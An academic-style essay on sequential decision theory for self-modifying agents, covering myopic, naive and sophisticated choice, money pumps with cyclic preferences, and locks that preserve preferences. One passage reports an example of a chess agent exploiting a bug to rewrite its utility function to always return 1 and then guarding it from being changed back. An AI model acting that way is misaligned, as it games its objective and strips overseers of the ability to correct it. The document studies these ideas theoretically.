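# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice in sequences of self-modifications

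## Choice sequences, plans and self-modification

Sequential decision theory studies series of choices in which what an agent chooses now determines what it can choose later. Philosophers and economists have mostly applied it to people, such as someone who keeps putting off saving, but it applies equally well to an agent that can rewrite itself. A self-modification is a choice by which an agent changes its own design, possibly including its preferences or its way of deciding. The successor is the agent that exists afterwards and makes the next choice. An agent offered only one self-modification just has to consider whether it would like the result, but an agent offered several also has to consider what its successor will do next.

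Decision theorists describe several ways of handling such a series. A myopic agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A naive agent starts on the plan that now looks best, without asking whether it will later depart from it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. By being resolute, an agent whose preferences don't fit together might be able to keep those preferences and still avoid the trouble they would otherwise cause. Whether that works may well depend on what is wrong with the preferences.

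### Trees, plans and prospects

A decision tree represents a series of choices as a branching diagram. At a choice point, the agent picks a branch. At a chance point, an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. Every path ends in a final outcome, which Gustafsson (2022) defines in *Money-Pump Arguments* as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect is an outcome or a probability distribution over outcomes. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent could reach while following it. Each plan leads to one prospect, so an agent can compare plans by comparing their prospects.

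Preference here means a judgement that one prospect is more desirable than another. Some economists instead use the word for a disposition to choose. On that usage nobody could choose against a preference, which would leave little room for resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements.

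Ulysses' voyage past the sirens is the usual example of why a series of choices differs from a single choice. The sirens' singing lures sailors to stay on their island, and Ulysses wants to hear it and still get home to Ithaca. Before reaching the island, he can have his crew tie him to the mast or sail on unrestrained. If they tie him, he has no more choices to make and gets home with some humiliation. If he sails unrestrained, he hears the song and then chooses between staying for good and sailing home. He therefore has three possible plans, since the plan to be tied up never reaches the second choice point. At the outset he ranks getting home unrestrained first, getting home in ropes second, and staying with the sirens last.

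If Ulysses could pick one of those three outcomes in a single choice, he would take the one he ranks first. In the series, getting that outcome requires a choice at the island, and by then the song will have changed his preferences. He foresees this with certainty, but a plan consists of choices, and his later self will make some of them. Gustafsson counts a plan as available at a choice point only if the agent can follow it intentionally from there, and it is unclear whether Ulysses can do that with the plan he likes best.

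It is hard to deny that Ulysses does well to have himself tied to the mast. Some philosophers still deny that he is an exemplary agent, because his present self has to restrain his future self, and the voyage goes worse by his original standards than it could have.

### Coherent and incoherent preferences

The standard theory of single choices is expected utility theory. An agent conforms to it if one can assign a number $u(o)$ to every outcome $o$ such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

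$$\sum_o u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o u(o)\,p_Y(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under X. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that, for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, such numbers exist just when the agent's preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
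- Independence: adding the same chance of a third prospect to both of two prospects does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, the agent is indifferent between Y and some lottery over X and Z.

Preferences are incoherent if they violate one of these axioms or shift predictably over time. Cyclic preferences are the clearest case. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which violates Transitivity.

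Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, and one can tell this apart from indifference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a woman called Kay finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. If she were indifferent, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, but she still finds neither option better.

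Unusual attitudes to risk can violate Independence, as in a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If both options lose the $2,400 on those 66 tickets, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people now prefer the $2,500 gamble. Independence implies that their preference should stay the same, because both options lost the same prize on the same tickets.

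Present bias is a different fault. A person with present bias may have coherent preferences at any given moment, but they reverse as time passes. Well in advance, she prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one, but once the smaller reward is close enough, she prefers that. For example, a worker might always plan to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each payday.

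Many philosophers, however, think that rationality doesn't require Completeness, because it governs the judgements an agent has without requiring the agent to have a judgement about everything. Some also defend Allais' preferences as rational.

### Money pumps and separability

The best-known argument against incoherent preferences is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a scholar holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges him $20 each time he swaps his contract for one he prefers.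 After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

Such a loss counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. The argument also needs a fee small enough for the agent to pay. Gustafsson ensures that there is one by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y.

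He counts a set of preferences as irrational in every situation if it would force an agent into irrational choices in some possible situation, so the likelihood of the set-up does not matter. A critic may dismiss this argument for scholars who will never meet such a dean. It is harder to dismiss for an agent that can rewrite itself, because the agent can always switch to any design within its reach, without an exploiter to offer the switch. The agent could also lose computing time instead of money, as long as it minds the loss.

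Most of these arguments rest on the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. It makes past branches irrelevant, along with any resolutions the agent made while they were still open. Suppose Ulysses had sailed unrestrained with a firm resolution to go home. Under separability, that resolution gives him no reason to go home once he reaches the island, unless he then cares about keeping resolutions. Backward induction, which solves a tree from its last choices to its first, assumes separability. Some versions of resolute choice deny it, and much of the dispute over resoluteness is about whether denying it is legitimate.

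### Whose preferences judge the next step

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives two formal models of an agent that rewrites itself. In the policy modification model, every action has two parts, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$. The part $\check{a}_t$ affects the world, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy (the rule for turning past experience into action) that the agent will use for its next choice. The utility function stays the same. In the utility modification model, the action is $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$, and the agent chooses the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that its successor will act on.

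Their example of policy modification is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Their example of utility modification is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent then always has a perfect score, and its only remaining goal is to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

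Everitt and colleagues sort modifications by which part of the agent changes. For a series of choices, it matters more whose preferences are used to evaluate the next step, and these can stay fixed while the agent's design changes. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard describes an agent that judges every proposed rewrite by its current utility function, and proves that it will not choose to modify that function. His proof assumes that the agent has a utility function. No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, because utility would have to fall at every step around the cycle and still return to its starting value, so the proof does not cover agents with such preferences.

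Standard money-pump trees also hold the agent's preferences constant throughout. Gustafsson uses this to answer the philosopher Brian Hedden, who defends money-pumped agents by likening them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in that game does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated, though neither has been irrational. Hedden suggests that the same may be true of the successive stages of one agent. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players wanting different things, whereas the stages of an agent in a money pump all want the same things. Each stage also knows what the earlier ones did, so they ought to be able to coordinate.

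That reply is no longer available if each rewrite also changes the preferences the agent will use to judge the next one. The starting agent and its successors then want different things, so they can all regret a result without any of them having been irrational. Ulysses is a case of this sort, except that the Sirens' song changes his preferences, whereas a self-modifying agent changes its own.

Another objection to assuming fixed preferences is that a real agent in a money pump would notice what was happening and revise its preferences. Gustafsson grants that this would not be irrational, but he says that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. A self-modifying agent can choose to revise its preferences in this way, and if it does, it escapes by no longer having cyclic preferences.

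### Three designs

In this invented example, an agent of design A prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, where the letters stand for designs it might end up with. "A minus" is design A less a small fee. The agent prefers A to A minus, A minus to B, and C to A minus.

In Tree 1 the agent gets up to three offers to change its design, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B to A minus. If the agent refuses an offer, it keeps its current design and gets no more offers. This is Gustafsson's standard money pump with designs in place of goods.

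In Tree 2, the agent is offered the chance to seal design A for the fee, to become B for good, and to become C for good. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all three leaves the agent with A without paying the fee. The seal is a lock, a modification that removes the ability to make certain later modifications. The agent cares about the seal only because of the fee, so sealed A counts as A minus. The structure comes from *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, where Gustafsson and Rabinowicz intended it for agents that look ahead.

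The two trees have the same four endings and differ only in how the agent gets to them:

| Ending | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | refuse the first offer | refuse all three offers |
| C | accept one, refuse the second | refuse two, accept the third |
| B | accept two, refuse the third | refuse one, accept the second |
| A minus | accept all three offers | accept the first offer |

In both trees, whichever agent faces an offer evaluates it by the cyclic ranking. Tree 2 needs no special assumption for this, because any acceptance ends the series and so only the unchanged agent ever makes a choice. In Tree 1, a successor of design C decides about the second offer and a successor of design B about the third, so we have to assume that any new preferences those designs bring take effect only after the offers end.

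### Graded change

The other example drops that stipulation. An agent can take up to three successive steps of value change, and refusing any step ends the offers. The example is based on a story about Gandhi and a series of pills that would each slightly weaken his pacifism. The numbers below are also illustrative, and give the value that each agent in the series places on ending after a given number of steps.

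| | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 5 | 2 | −10 |
| Agent after one step | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent after two steps | | | 7 | 9 |

The numbers in the table can be compared only within a row, because each row has its own scale. The 5 in the starting agent's row is therefore not equivalent to the 5 below it, and adding up a column would be meaningless. Only the order of the numbers within a row matters, because the example involves no chance. The last row has two entries because an agent that has taken two steps can only stop there or take the third.

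No row contains a cycle or a gap, so each agent's ranking is coherent on its own. Any problem lies in the differences between rows. The starting agent most wants to end after one step, its successor after two, and the successor's successor after three. The starting agent can foresee these changes in preference, as Ulysses could.

### What "stable" means

An agent is stable if it keeps its present preferences although it has the chance to change them. This is different from making no further changes. An agent that has taken all three steps of graded change makes no more changes because it is offered no more, but it has lost the preferences it started with. A stable agent may also keep rewriting everything about itself except its preferences. Everitt and colleagues call a policy "non-modifying" if it always selects itself as the next policy. This condition is stricter than stability because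 it would exclude a rewrite that made the code run faster and left the agent's behaviour essentially unchanged.

Self-approval is a separate matter again, because an agent can approve of its own kind and still turn into something else. *Reflective stability*, by the AI researcher Yudkowsky, describes a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility passes some threshold. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, which makes it "reflectively consistent" in his terms. But it might also approve of building an agent that maximizes expected utility, so it is not "reflectively stable", a term he reserves for agents that would only build successors like themselves in the relevant respect. Conversely, the agent in the three-designs example ranks being C above being A, which is hardly self-approval, but it will keep A's preferences if it pays for the seal in Tree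 2.

Stability is also a property of a particular agent at a particular point in the series. If the starting agent in the graded example takes one step and its successor turns down the next, the successor is stable but the starting agent was not.

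## Myopic and naive choice: acting without predicting one's later choices

How far an agent drifts from its starting preferences depends partly on how much of the series of offers it considers at each step. Neither a myopic nor a naive agent tries to predict what it will choose later, but a naive agent, unlike a myopic one, looks at the later offers.

### One step or the whole plan

A myopic agent compares accepting the current offer with refusing it, as if nothing came afterwards. On Gustafsson's definition, a naive agent considers the prospects of all the available plans and works out which prospects would be worth choosing if it could pick any of them directly. It then starts on a plan that leads to one of those prospects, without considering whether it will later depart from the plan. At the next choice point, it does the same with the remaining plans.

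Suppose an agent can take up to two steps of self-modification. It values staying as it is at 0, stopping after the first step at −1, and completing both steps at 5. For example, the first step might remove an old memory system and the second install a better one. The myopic agent compares −1 with 0 and refuses the first step. The naive agent compares all three values and takes the first step, intending to take the second. If its successor values the outcomes in the same way, it completes both steps. But if the first step also changes the agent's preferences, and the successor chooses to stop there, the outcome is worth −1 by the starting agent's values, which is worse than the 0 the myopic agent gets by refusing.

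The myopic agent can also accept a change that the naive agent refuses. If an agent can either accept a permanent change worth 1 now or refuse it and get an offer worth 5 later, the myopic agent accepts the first change, while the naive agent waits for the later offer.

Myopic choice only makes sense if each option can be valued as though the series stopped there. This condition is easy to meet in a series of offers, because the agent would always be left with some design. It is harder to meet in Ulysses' case, because sailing unrestrained doesn't lead to any outcome until he chooses again at the island, so it is unclear what a myopic Ulysses would be comparing.

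Some authors treat myopic and naive choice as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory uses "the naïve or myopic approach" for what Gustafsson calls naive choice. Its naive Ulysses assumes that all three of his plans are open to him and sets off on the one he likes best. He ignores what he knows about his future preferences, so he starts on a plan that he could have predicted he would abandon.

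### Strotz's consumer and Hammond's addict

The distinction between planning with and without regard to one's later choices comes from economics. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who has to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. At date $\tau$, the consumer values a consumption plan $C$ at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

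where $u$ is the satisfaction from what he consumes at date $t$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far that date is from the present. The weights move along with the present. The plan that was best at the start therefore generally stops being best, even if the consumer foresaw all his desires and means correctly.

Suppose he has 120 units to consume over three days. On the first day, he gives that day a weight of 1 and each of the next two days a weight of ½, and his satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what he consumes. The best plan then divides the stock in proportion to the weights, into 60, 30 and 30. On the second day he has 60 units left, but that day now has a weight of 1 and the last day still has ½, so the best plan is now 40 and 20. He consumes 40 units, although the day before he would have preferred to consume only 30.

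Strotz called someone who doesn't recognise this inconsistency a spendthrift. He also showed that the consumer will still choose his original plan at every later date only if $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, that is, if he discounts the future at a constant rate. With any other weights, a consumer who keeps replanning follows only the start of each plan before replacing it.

Strotz's consumer changes merely because time passes. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) retells a 1976 example from the economist Peter Hammond that is closer to self-modification, because the agent's own choice causes the change. A man is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has started, however, he prefers addiction to stopping. If he ignores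 this when deciding whether to start, he takes the drug intending to stop and becomes an addict.

Hammond called this man myopic. On Gustafsson's definitions he is naive, because he has a plan that covers both choices. According to *Myopic Separability*, a paper on consumer choice, Strotz already used "myopic plan" and "naive plan" interchangeably. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), likewise describes Strotz as distinguishing myopic from sophisticated choice. In the older literature, then, "myopic" is likely to mean what Gustafsson calls naive.

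There is some evidence that people choose naively. Hey and Lotito had 50 students at the University of York make choices in twelve decision trees involving chance, and also bid money for the right to play them. The study classified most of the students as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. The result is suggestive at best, because the method can only classify people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, and answers in such experiments are noisy. In earlier studies, people changed their answer to a repeated question roughly 25–35% of the time.

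### Choosing among plans with cyclic preferences

A naive agent has to compare whole plans, and the obvious rule is maximisation, which permits the agent to choose a prospect only if it prefers no other available prospect to that one. But the agent in the three-designs example prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and it prefers both A and C to A minus. For every prospect, there is another that the agent prefers, so maximisation permits none of them, and a naive agent that followed it could not choose a plan to start on.

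Gustafsson therefore uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which he takes from the political theorist Thomas Schwartz. The rule forbids a prospect X only if there is some available Y such that the agent prefers Y to X and also prefers Y to everything to which it prefers X. Losing to a single rival is thus not enough to exclude a prospect. The rival also has to beat everything that the prospect beats. In the three-designs example it works out as follows:

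| Prospect | Beats | Loses to | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A minus, B | C | Yes, because C does not beat B |
| B | C | A, A minus | Yes, because neither of them beats C |
| C | A, A minus | B | Yes, because B does not beat A or A minus |
| A minus | B | A, C | No, because A beats both A minus and B |

This verdict seems sensible, since the rule permits all three designs in the cycle but rules out paying for A when A is free. Schwartz had earlier proposed a rule for cyclic preferences that would also permit A minus, because A minus beats B, B beats C, C beats A and A beats A minus, so all four prospects form a larger cycle. A naive agent following that rule could set out intending to pay for what it already had.

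The Uncovered-Choice Rule has its own weakness in a series of choices, because whether it permits a prospect depends on what else is available. Here it excludes A minus only because A is available. Once the agent can no longer get A for free, the rule may permit A minus.

### The two trees solved

In Tree 1, the agent gets offers to change from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B to A minus. The myopic agent accepts each offer because it prefers C to A, B to C, and A minus to B. It ends up with its original design but has paid the fee.

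The naive agent begins with A, B and C as permissible goals. If it aims for A, it refuses the first offer and keeps A. If it aims for B or C, it accepts. At the second offer, the remaining prospects are C, B and A minus. The agent's preferences among these also form a cycle: it prefers B to C, C to A minus, and A minus to B. None of them beats both of the others, so the rule permits all three. The agent may therefore refuse the second offer and end with C.

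The naive agent may also accept the second offer, perhaps still aiming for B. The third offer is then a choice between B and A minus, and the agent prefers A minus. It can therefore end with A, C or A minus, but never with B, although B was a permissible goal at the first two choice points. Gustafsson concludes that naive choice does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences from exploitation. The rule permits exploitation but does not require it, since the agent may also keep A.

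Tree 2 offers the agent a seal on design A for the fee, then a permanent change to B, then a permanent change to C. The myopic agent compares each offer with its current design, A. It refuses the seal because it prefers A to A minus, and it refuses B because it prefers A to B. It then accepts C because it prefers C to A.

The naive agent also refuses the seal, because none of its permissible goals is A minus. At the second offer it can still get B, C or A. These again form a cycle, so it may take B, or it may refuse in order to get C or A. If it refuses, only C and A remain at the last offer, and it takes C. It therefore ends at B or C, and never at A, even if it refused the first two offers in order to get A.

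Neither agent pays the fee in Tree 2, so neither pays for something it could have kept for free. But both give up design A, which they could have kept by refusing every offer. If B and C bring new preferences, the agent permanently loses its old ones, even though no one set out to trap it. In Tree 1, the myopic agent gets design A back, but only by going through the whole cycle and paying at the end.

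### Drift

In the graded example, the starting agent values stopping after zero, one, two and three steps at 0, 5, 2 and −10. If it is myopic, it takes the first step because it values one step above none. Its successor values stopping after one step at 5 and after two at 7, so it takes the second. The agent after two steps values stopping there at 7 and going on at 9, so it takes the third.

The naive agent also takes all three steps, though it plans to stop after the first. Its successor plans to stop after the second, and the agent after that prefers to take all three. Both the myopic and the naive agent thus reach an ending that the starting agent values at −10, which is worse by its standards than refusing every step.

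Myopic and naive choice lead to different outcomes if one number changes. Suppose that, after one step, the agent valued two steps at 4 instead of 7 and still valued three at 6. A myopic agent would then stop after one step, since 4 is less than the 5 it already has. This is the ending that the starting agent likes best. A naive agent would continue in order to reach the 6 and would end up at −10 as before. In general, a naive agent can take an unattractive step to reach a later state it prefers, which a myopic agent never does.

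The general prediction is that both myopic and naive agents will drift. The agent making each modification approves of it, at least as part of a plan, but the original agent may reject the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes the same pattern in people, whose choices can each seem to suit their concerns but together serve those concerns badly. An agent can also drift by staying as it is, as when a naive agent with present bias keeps planning to repair itself at the next opportunity.

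Drift of this kind requires cyclic or changing preferences, at least when there are no chance events and refusing an offer leaves the agent unchanged. If the agent's preferences are coherent and fixed, every step a myopic agent accepts raises its utility. It may miss a better design that it can reach only through a worse one, but it can't end up worse off than it started. A naive agent with such preferences carries out its best plan, because nothing along the way makes another plan look better.

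An agent whose tastes change may still have no reason to revise its plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such cases "effectively consistent". A self-modifying agent would be in this position if its successors disagreed with it only about things that made no difference to the remaining choices.

### Is the agent merely uninformed?

It is sometimes a good defence of an agent that drifts to say that it did not know what was coming. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences might pay for a rewrite on Monday and find the same rewrite offered for free on Tuesday. Its only mistake, if it made one, was not knowing about Tuesday's offer.

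This is why a money-pump argument has to let the agent know the whole decision tree in advance. Gustafsson mentions the philosopher Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, rather than whether the exploiter knows more. That version suits self-modification better, since there may be no exploiter, only a series of available rewrites that the agent may or may not have anticipated.

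Neither agent goes wrong in Tree 1 for lack of information. A myopic agent that is shown the whole tree still assesses the first offer as if no others would follow. A naive agent uses its knowledge of the offers to list the plans, but it doesn't use what it knows about itself to predict its later choices. It could work out from its own preferences that it will prefer A minus to B at the third offer, yet it still starts on the plan that leads to B.

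In the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a contributor imagines someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings. If this person knows that someone is trying to pump them, they will refuse the trade, since no rule requires them to be myopic. This is a fair reply to the standard money pump. The myopic agent's loss in Tree 1 depends on both the cyclic preferences and the myopia, so a defender of cyclic preferences can always blame the myopia. Gustafsson accepts that the standard version is unconvincing for this reason, and relies instead on trees in which agents with foresight also lose.

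Choosing one step at a time is sometimes reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory distinguishes an agent that doesn't suspect that it is unaware of anything from one that does. An agent of the first kind that has no idea further offers are coming cannot take them into account. The decision tree as it understands it has a single choice point, so choosing myopically is the same as considering the whole tree. Similarly, an agent in the graded example may have no way of knowing that the first step will alter its values. The starting agent would regret the result, even though its reasoning was not faulty.

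An agent that suspects there will be more offers can try to estimate how likely they are and how good or bad they would be. The entry mentions a proposal to base such estimates on past occasions when something unforeseen happened. One-step choice is still reasonable if the agent expects later offers to be much the same whatever it does now, because they then give it no reason to prefer one branch to the other. It is less reasonable when accepting one offer makes the next possible, as in Tree 1 and the graded example. An agent that has already rewritten itself several times can also use that record to predict further offers, so its failure to consider them becomes harder to excuse each time.

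Uncertainty can even be a reason not to choose one step at a time. Strotz observed that people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will pay to keep more choices open. A myopic agent sees no value in keeping choices open, since it chooses as though it will never have another choice to make. If Tree 2 offered both the permanent change to C and an otherwise identical change that the agent could later undo, a myopic agent would be indifferent between them, and it would take the permanent one if that were even slightly cheaper.

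## Sophisticated choice: predicting what the successor will choose

A naive agent may start towards B in Tree 1 even though its preferences imply that it will swap B for A minus at the last offer. Before it moves, a sophisticated agent predicts what it, or its successor, will choose at every later point, and compares only the endings its present options would lead to. Ulysses reasons this way when he has himself tied to the mast, because he knows that if he sailed unrestrained he would go to the sirens.

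### Backward induction

The last choice in a series is the easiest to predict, because it doesn't depend on any later one. Backward induction therefore starts there:

1. Take a choice point with no further choices after it, and find the ending that the agent at that point would choose.
2. Put that ending in place of the choice point.
3. Do the same for the choice points that now come last, until only the present choice remains.

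If the agent's preferences stay fixed and a utility function represents them, this comes down to computing a value $v(n)$ for each point $n$ in the tree. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, gives the rules. The value of an ending is its expected utility. The value of a chance point is the average value of the points that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. At a choice point the agent takes the best branch, so

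$$v(n) = \max_{n'} v(n'),$$

where $n'$ ranges over the points directly after $n$.

An agent with cyclic preferences has no utilities to pass back, but it can still use the procedure in a series of offers. Each offer gives it two options, so it only has to know which of two endings it prefers. It doesn't need the Uncovered-Choice Rule because it never has to choose among three designs at once.

Changing preferences need more care. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, treat an agent that decides at each date whether to stop, and whose ranking of plans may differ from one date to the next. If $V_t$ is the value the agent puts on a plan at date $t$, its sophisticated choice at that date is

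$$\tilde a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; V_t(a, \tilde a_{t+1}, \dots, \tilde a_T),$$

where $\tilde a_{t+1}, \dots, \tilde a_T$ are the later choices, already solved in the same way with the later values. The successor's values settle what the successor will do, and after that they play no part. The present agent judges the result by its own values.

For this reason, the agent has to pass back the predicted ending rather than the value its successor assigns to it. In the graded example, the successor after one step values the end of the series at 6. If the starting agent adopted that value, it would think the first step was worth 6 and take it, even though the end is worth −10 by its own values.

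### The two trees again

In Tree 1, the agent would accept the last offer, which is to swap B for A minus, so accepting B at the second offer would lead to A minus. The agent prefers C to A minus, so it would refuse B and stay at C. Accepting C at the first offer would therefore lead to C, which the agent prefers to A. It accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends at C without paying the fee.

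Results like this persuaded many philosophers that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, traces the view to Frederic Schick and Edward McClennen, and says he argued for it himself in 1995. Even if they had been right, foresight would not have made the agent stable, since in Tree 1 the agent knowingly gives up design A and any preferences that go with it.

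The outcome is different in Tree 2, where the last offer is a permanent change to C. The agent would accept that offer because it prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would accept B. This means that refusing the seal would lead to B. The agent prefers A minus to B, so it pays for the seal.

The sophisticated agent has paid to keep design A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Myopic and naive agents lose design A in this tree but keep their money. The sophisticated agent is stable here, but it is the only one of the three that can be exploited.

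Gustafsson describes a longer tree of the same kind in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for what it already has, provided that small differences in price don't change its preferences. Such a tree can be built by repeating the cycle of offers as many times as necessary. Each offer costs a penny more than the next one and gives a design that the agent prefers to the next one's. At every point, the agent would rather pay the extra penny than decline and get what it would choose later.

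One might reply that the agent makes no mistake in paying, because it can't make its later self refuse both B and C and so can't really have A for free. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the agent's preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences themselves. The only thing stopping the agent from keeping A is that its later self would act on the same cyclic preferences.

### Graded change and the price of a lock

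In the graded example, the agent after two steps prefers going on, which it values at 9, to stopping, which it values at 7. The agent after one step would most like to end after two, but it can predict that its successor wouldn't stop there. It therefore has to choose between stopping at once, which it values at 5, and going to the end, which it values at 6, so it takes the second step. This leaves the starting agent to choose between refusing, which it values at 0, and ending after three steps, which it values at −10, so it refuses.

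The agent keeps its preferences but misses the outcome it ranks first, stopping after one step. But suppose that the agent after one step valued the end at 1 instead of 6. It would still prefer two steps to one, but it would stop because a second step would lead to a third. The starting agent could then take the first step and get 5. It would be relying on its successor's foresight as well as its values, because a naive successor would continue in the hope of getting 7 and go all the way to the end.

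An agent may need several rounds of reasoning to predict a successor that is itself predicting later choices. Hu and Zhou consider a naive agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and each time expects its later selves to act as they did the time before. They prove that in a problem with $T$ periods, the agent behaves like a sophisticated one after at most $T-1$ rounds, and they propose using the number of rounds it needs to measure how inconsistent its preferences are.

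The altered graded example, with three periods, needs both rounds that this bound allows. At first, all three agents take their steps. After one round, the starting agent refuses its step because it expects its successors to continue to the end, while the agent after one step has learned to stop. After the second round, the starting agent expects its successor to stop, so it takes the step. An agent with a little foresight may therefore do worse than one with more, because it turns down a change that would have been safe. A self-modifying agent usually can't rehearse a series of rewrites, so it has to work through these rounds by reasoning.

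If the original example also lets the agent take one step and lock out the rest, at a loss of 1 in value, the starting agent compares 5 − 1 = 4 with 0 and chooses the lock. It would accept any loss below 5. In the altered example, where its successor would stop anyway, it would give up nothing for the lock. The lock's value depends on the choices the agent predicts it would otherwise make later, so an agent that doesn't make such predictions has no reason to choose one.

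The starting agent gives up some of its values to get a change it wants, and accepts a loss to stop the change from going further, so the lock doesn't make it stable. Its successor regrets the lock because, by its own values, it is stuck at 5 when it could have had 6. In Tree 2, no agent regrets the seal in this way, because the agent that chooses the seal has the same preferences as the agent the seal restrains.

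### How the number of offers matters

The agent with cyclic preferences stopped at C in Tree 1, but this depended on there being three offers. Suppose more generally that each offer lets the agent move one step round the cycle, from A to C, C to B, or B to A, for a fee too small to reverse any preference. As in Tree 1, any new preferences take effect only after the offers end.

If a refusal ends the series, the outcome depends on whether the number of offers left is even or odd. With one offer left, the agent accepts, because it always prefers the next design to its present one. With two left, it refuses, because if it accepted, it would also accept the last offer and end up two steps along. In a cycle of three, that is a design it likes less than its present one. From A, for instance, it would reach B. With three left, it accepts, because it would then refuse the next offer and so move only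 one step.

This pattern continues. When an even number of steps remain, the agent stays put because accepting would lead two steps on. When the number is odd, accepting leads exactly one step on, so the agent accepts and then stops.

If a refused offer comes back at the next stage, the agent instead accepts every offer. Rabinowicz discovered this version of the pump in 1997, and it overturned his earlier view that foresight stops it. At the last stage, the agent accepts whatever it is offered. At the stage before, it knows that it will accept the last offer in any case, so it is choosing between one step and two. It chooses two, because the second step always leads to a design that it prefers to the one it would reach after the first. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, because accepting now adds one more step to however many will follow.

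| Offers | A refusal ends the series | A refused offer comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one step, to C | one step, to C |
| 2 | stays at A | two steps, to B |
| 3 | one step, to C | three steps, back to A |
| 4 | stays at A | four steps, to C again |

When offers come back, an agent that gets three offers pays three fees and ends up with the design it started with. With four, it pays four fees for C, which it could have had for one. With two, it ends at B, which it likes less than its original design. Refusing every offer would have been better in that case too, yet each acceptance was the better choice given what the agent knew it would do next.

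A lock that keeps the agent at design A would help it in some of these cases. If the agent expects two returning offers, it would pay a small price for the lock, because it would otherwise end at B and it prefers A to B. If it expects three, it would pay anything less than the total of the three fees. If it expects one or four, it wouldn't buy the lock, because it would otherwise end at C and it prefers C to A.

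Returning offers are the natural case for self-modification, even without an exploiter, because a rewrite that an agent turns down today will usually still be available tomorrow. Looking ahead does not protect an agent whose refusals don't last.

The even-odd result, however, is specific to cycles of three. In a longer cycle, an agent may prefer the design two steps on to its present one, and it would then accept two offers in a case where an agent in a three-design cycle would refuse. Rabinowicz proves a weaker result for cycles of any length, provided that a refusal ends the series. The agent never completes a full round and never ends with a design it likes less than the one it started with, because it correctly predicts where the first step will lead and takes that step only if it prefers that ending.

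### Trust after an irrational move

An agent using backward induction predicts rational choices at every point in the tree, even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that has just made a move it had conclusive reason not to make has some evidence that it won't reason well about the next one.

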